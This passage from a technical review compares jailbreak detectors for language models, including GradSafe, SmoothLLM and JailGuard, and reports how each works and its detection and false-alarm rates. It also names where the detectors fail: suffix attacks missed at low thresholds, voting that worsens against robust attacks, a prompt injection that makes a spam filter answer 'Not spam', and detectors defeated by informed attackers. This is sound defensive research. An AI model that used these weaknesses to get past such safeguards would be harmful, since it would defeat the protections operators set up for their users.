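These rates include prompts that the model would have refused without a detector. Vicuna alone refused 23.3%, so the first check added only about six percentage points. Using both checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 76.7% to 25.7%, a reduction of about two-thirds. With both checks, Vicuna's refusal rate ranged from 49.2% to 100%, depending on the attack.

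The false positive rates are less certain because the test set had only 100 ordinary prompts, and Hu and colleagues had excluded toxic and incomplete requests, which real users do send.

The measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. A reply without a refusal phrase can still be harmless, because the model may have misunderstood the request. GPT-4 judged 46.4% of attacks successful against undefended Vicuna and 13.0% successful with the detector. The detector still helped, but checking only for refusal phrases had greatly overstated how often attacks succeeded against the undefended model.

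With $N = P = 10$, Gradient Cuff makes $N(P+1) = 110$ model calls for a prompt that passes the first check. Running them in parallel limited the time on Vicuna to 4.59 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds without the detector. The defender also needs access to the embeddings, so a company can use Gradient Cuff on its own model but not on one it reaches only through another company's service.

### GradSafe compares the direction of gradients

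*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) needs far less computation, because the model doesn't have to write a reply. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which is how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Xie, Fang and colleagues expect the gradient to have a characteristic direction for harmful prompts, because agreeing to them conflicts with the model's safety training.

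To prepare the detector, they compute gradients for two harmful and two harmless prompts and cut each weight matrix into rows and columns. For Llama-2 with seven billion weights, this gives about 2.5 million slices. In each slice, they average the gradients of the two harmful prompts and measure the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and that average. They keep the roughly 200,000 slices where the similarity is more than 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones.

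For a new prompt, GradSafe computes the gradient for the reply "Sure", takes its cosine similarity with the stored average in each chosen slice, and flags the prompt if the mean similarity exceeds 0.25. This takes one forward and one backward pass. Unlike GraN, GradSafe uses the gradient's direction and a fixed reply, so high confidence doesn't automatically shrink the score.

Xie and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the detection rate. They compare GradSafe with Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 trained on about 10,000 prompts and replies to recognise unsafe content. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard 0.635. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, they scored 0.936 and 0.889 respectively.

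At the 0.25 threshold, GradSafe caught 95.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts with a precision of 85.6%. That works out to about 32 false alarms among the 250 safe prompts, or 13%. This rate is high, although XSTest was built to provoke false alarms.

Two further experiments support the link to safety training. In the first, on the version of Llama-2 without such training, the XSTest score fell to 0.574, not far above the 0.444 expected from random scores. In the second, replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" barely changed the score (0.914), while the uninformative reply "I" reduced it to 0.687.

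GradSafe may therefore recognise harmful requests more than signs of an attack. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and many unsafe prompts are undisguised requests. Recognising harmful requests is useful to an operator who wants to stop harmful answers, but it doesn't show how well GradSafe handles carefully disguised ones. Xie and colleagues don't specify what the attacker knows and didn't test GradSafe against attacks designed with knowledge of it, though they acknowledge that publishing the code could help people develop such attacks.

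### Changing the prompt at random

Some jailbreaks end in a string of odd characters chosen by a computer search. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in these strings could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The SmoothLLM defence makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt, changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random, and collects the model's replies. It then takes a majority vote on whether the replies comply with a forbidden request, and returns one that agrees with the majority.

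On Vicuna, the suffix attack GCG succeeded 98% of the time without a defence. When SmoothLLM used two copies of the prompt and replaced 10% of the characters in each, GCG succeeded 13.9% of the time. With more than six copies, the rate could fall below 1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in fluent language, and only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

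Voting over altered copies works well only when the attack is fragile. If each copy defeats the attack 80% of the time, and the copies are independent, a vote of ten defeats it 99.4% of the time. But if each copy defeats it only 40% of the time, the vote defeats it only 37% of the time, which is worse than using one copy. Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM, but it assumes that the attack fails once a certain number of its characters change. Randomised smoothing for images needs no such assumption about the attack.

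SmoothLLM needs $N$ model calls, typically no more than 20, and works without access to the weights. It also lowers the quality of ordinary answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character changes can make ordinary prompts impossible to understand, and proposes random changes that preserve meaning.

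Hu and colleagues got much worse results for SmoothLLM, which stopped only 55.6% of GCG attacks on Vicuna in their test, even with 110 copies of each prompt. They changed 20% of the characters in each copy and counted only replies with a refusal phrase as safe. Robey and colleagues had noticed that a model given a badly damaged prompt often replies that the question makes no sense, and that some judges count such replies as successful jailbreaks. This may explain part of the difference.

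*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's replies to variants of a prompt, rather than relying on refusal phrases. It creates $N$ variants, for example by inserting or deleting characters, replacing words or translating the text, and turns each reply into a vector. For each reply, it computes the cosine similarities with all the replies and divides them by their sum, which gives a list that adds up to 1. It then computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between every pair of lists and flags the prompt if any value reaches a threshold, which is 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5.

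Suppose two of three replies are refusals with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the third complies and has a similarity of 0.3 to each refusal. The divergence between the first reply's list of similarities and the third's is about 0.51, so JailGuard raises an alarm. If all three replies had similarities of 0.9 to one another, every divergence would be about 0.004.

This comparison also suits prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the model has been asked to process. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, hidden instructions make a spam filter answer "Not spam", a reply that contains neither harmful content nor a refusal. But an innocent request with many good answers, such as one for a poem, could also produce varied replies. Like SmoothLLM, JailGuard needs a reply to every variant, and both depend on random changes disrupting the attack.

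### Cheaper signals from a single run

Newer detectors are designed to avoid the repeated calls. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) place an instruction to respond affirmatively before the prompt and use the model's confidence in the first token of its reply. They also rescale the logits to widen the difference between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. The model has to compute this token anyway, so the detector adds almost no computation.

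*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) returns to predictive entropy, but computes it at each token of the prompt from the model's intermediate layers. In one comparison, a jailbreak and an ordinary prompt had similar average entropy, but the jailbreak's entropy changed steadily in one direction over the prompt, which a detector that uses only the average would miss. Both methods depend on the model's confidence, which image attackers learned to control.

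### Detection at 5% and 1% false alarms

The detectors' designers used different prompts, judges and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including GradSafe, on the same twelve families of jailbreaks. They ran the tests on four models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven or eight billion weights, which are small and old by current standards. They set the thresholds using real users' prompts. The table gives detection rates averaged over the families, and its last two columns show the best of the four detectors at each target.

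| Model | GradSafe, AUROC | GradSafe at 1% | GradSafe at 5% | Best detector at 1% | Best detector at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% | 41.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.786 | 17.8% | 35.0% | 28.6% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 0.806 | 21.3% | 41.0% | 36.9% | 55.4% |

Tehabsim and colleagues adapted GradSafe to the last three models themselves, so those results may understate how well it would work if its designers had adapted it. But even on Llama-2, with the official settings, its detection rate fell by more than two-thirds when the target false-positive rate dropped from 5% to 1%. A chatbot with many innocent users may need the lower target, since most alarms are false when attacks are rare.

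Setting the 5% threshold on curated instructions instead made GradSafe look better than it was. On Mistral, it then caught 75.4% of attacks but flagged 30.4% of real users' prompts.

Detection rates also vary widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. On Llama-2, GradSafe caught 81.2% of one family of suffix attacks at the 5% target and none at 1%. A simple filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability caught all of that family at 1%, but averaged only 17.1% over the twelve attacks. An operator could combine the two, but their combined false alarms would have to stay within the target.

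The choice of reference prompts also affects which attacks a detector catches. Another of the four detectors compares each prompt with 800 harmful and 800 harmless examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling the suffix attacks, its detection rate for suffix attacks on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average rate for the other attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of both the suffix attacks and the other families.

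Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of practical harm. They therefore treat their detection rates as measuring how many attack prompts a detector recognises, rather than how much harm it prevents.

They also assume the attacker submits published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector, so the low detection rates can't be due to unusually capable attackers. In tests with informed attackers, Robey and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report that their own detectors mostly remained effective, but *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that GradSafe became ineffective.
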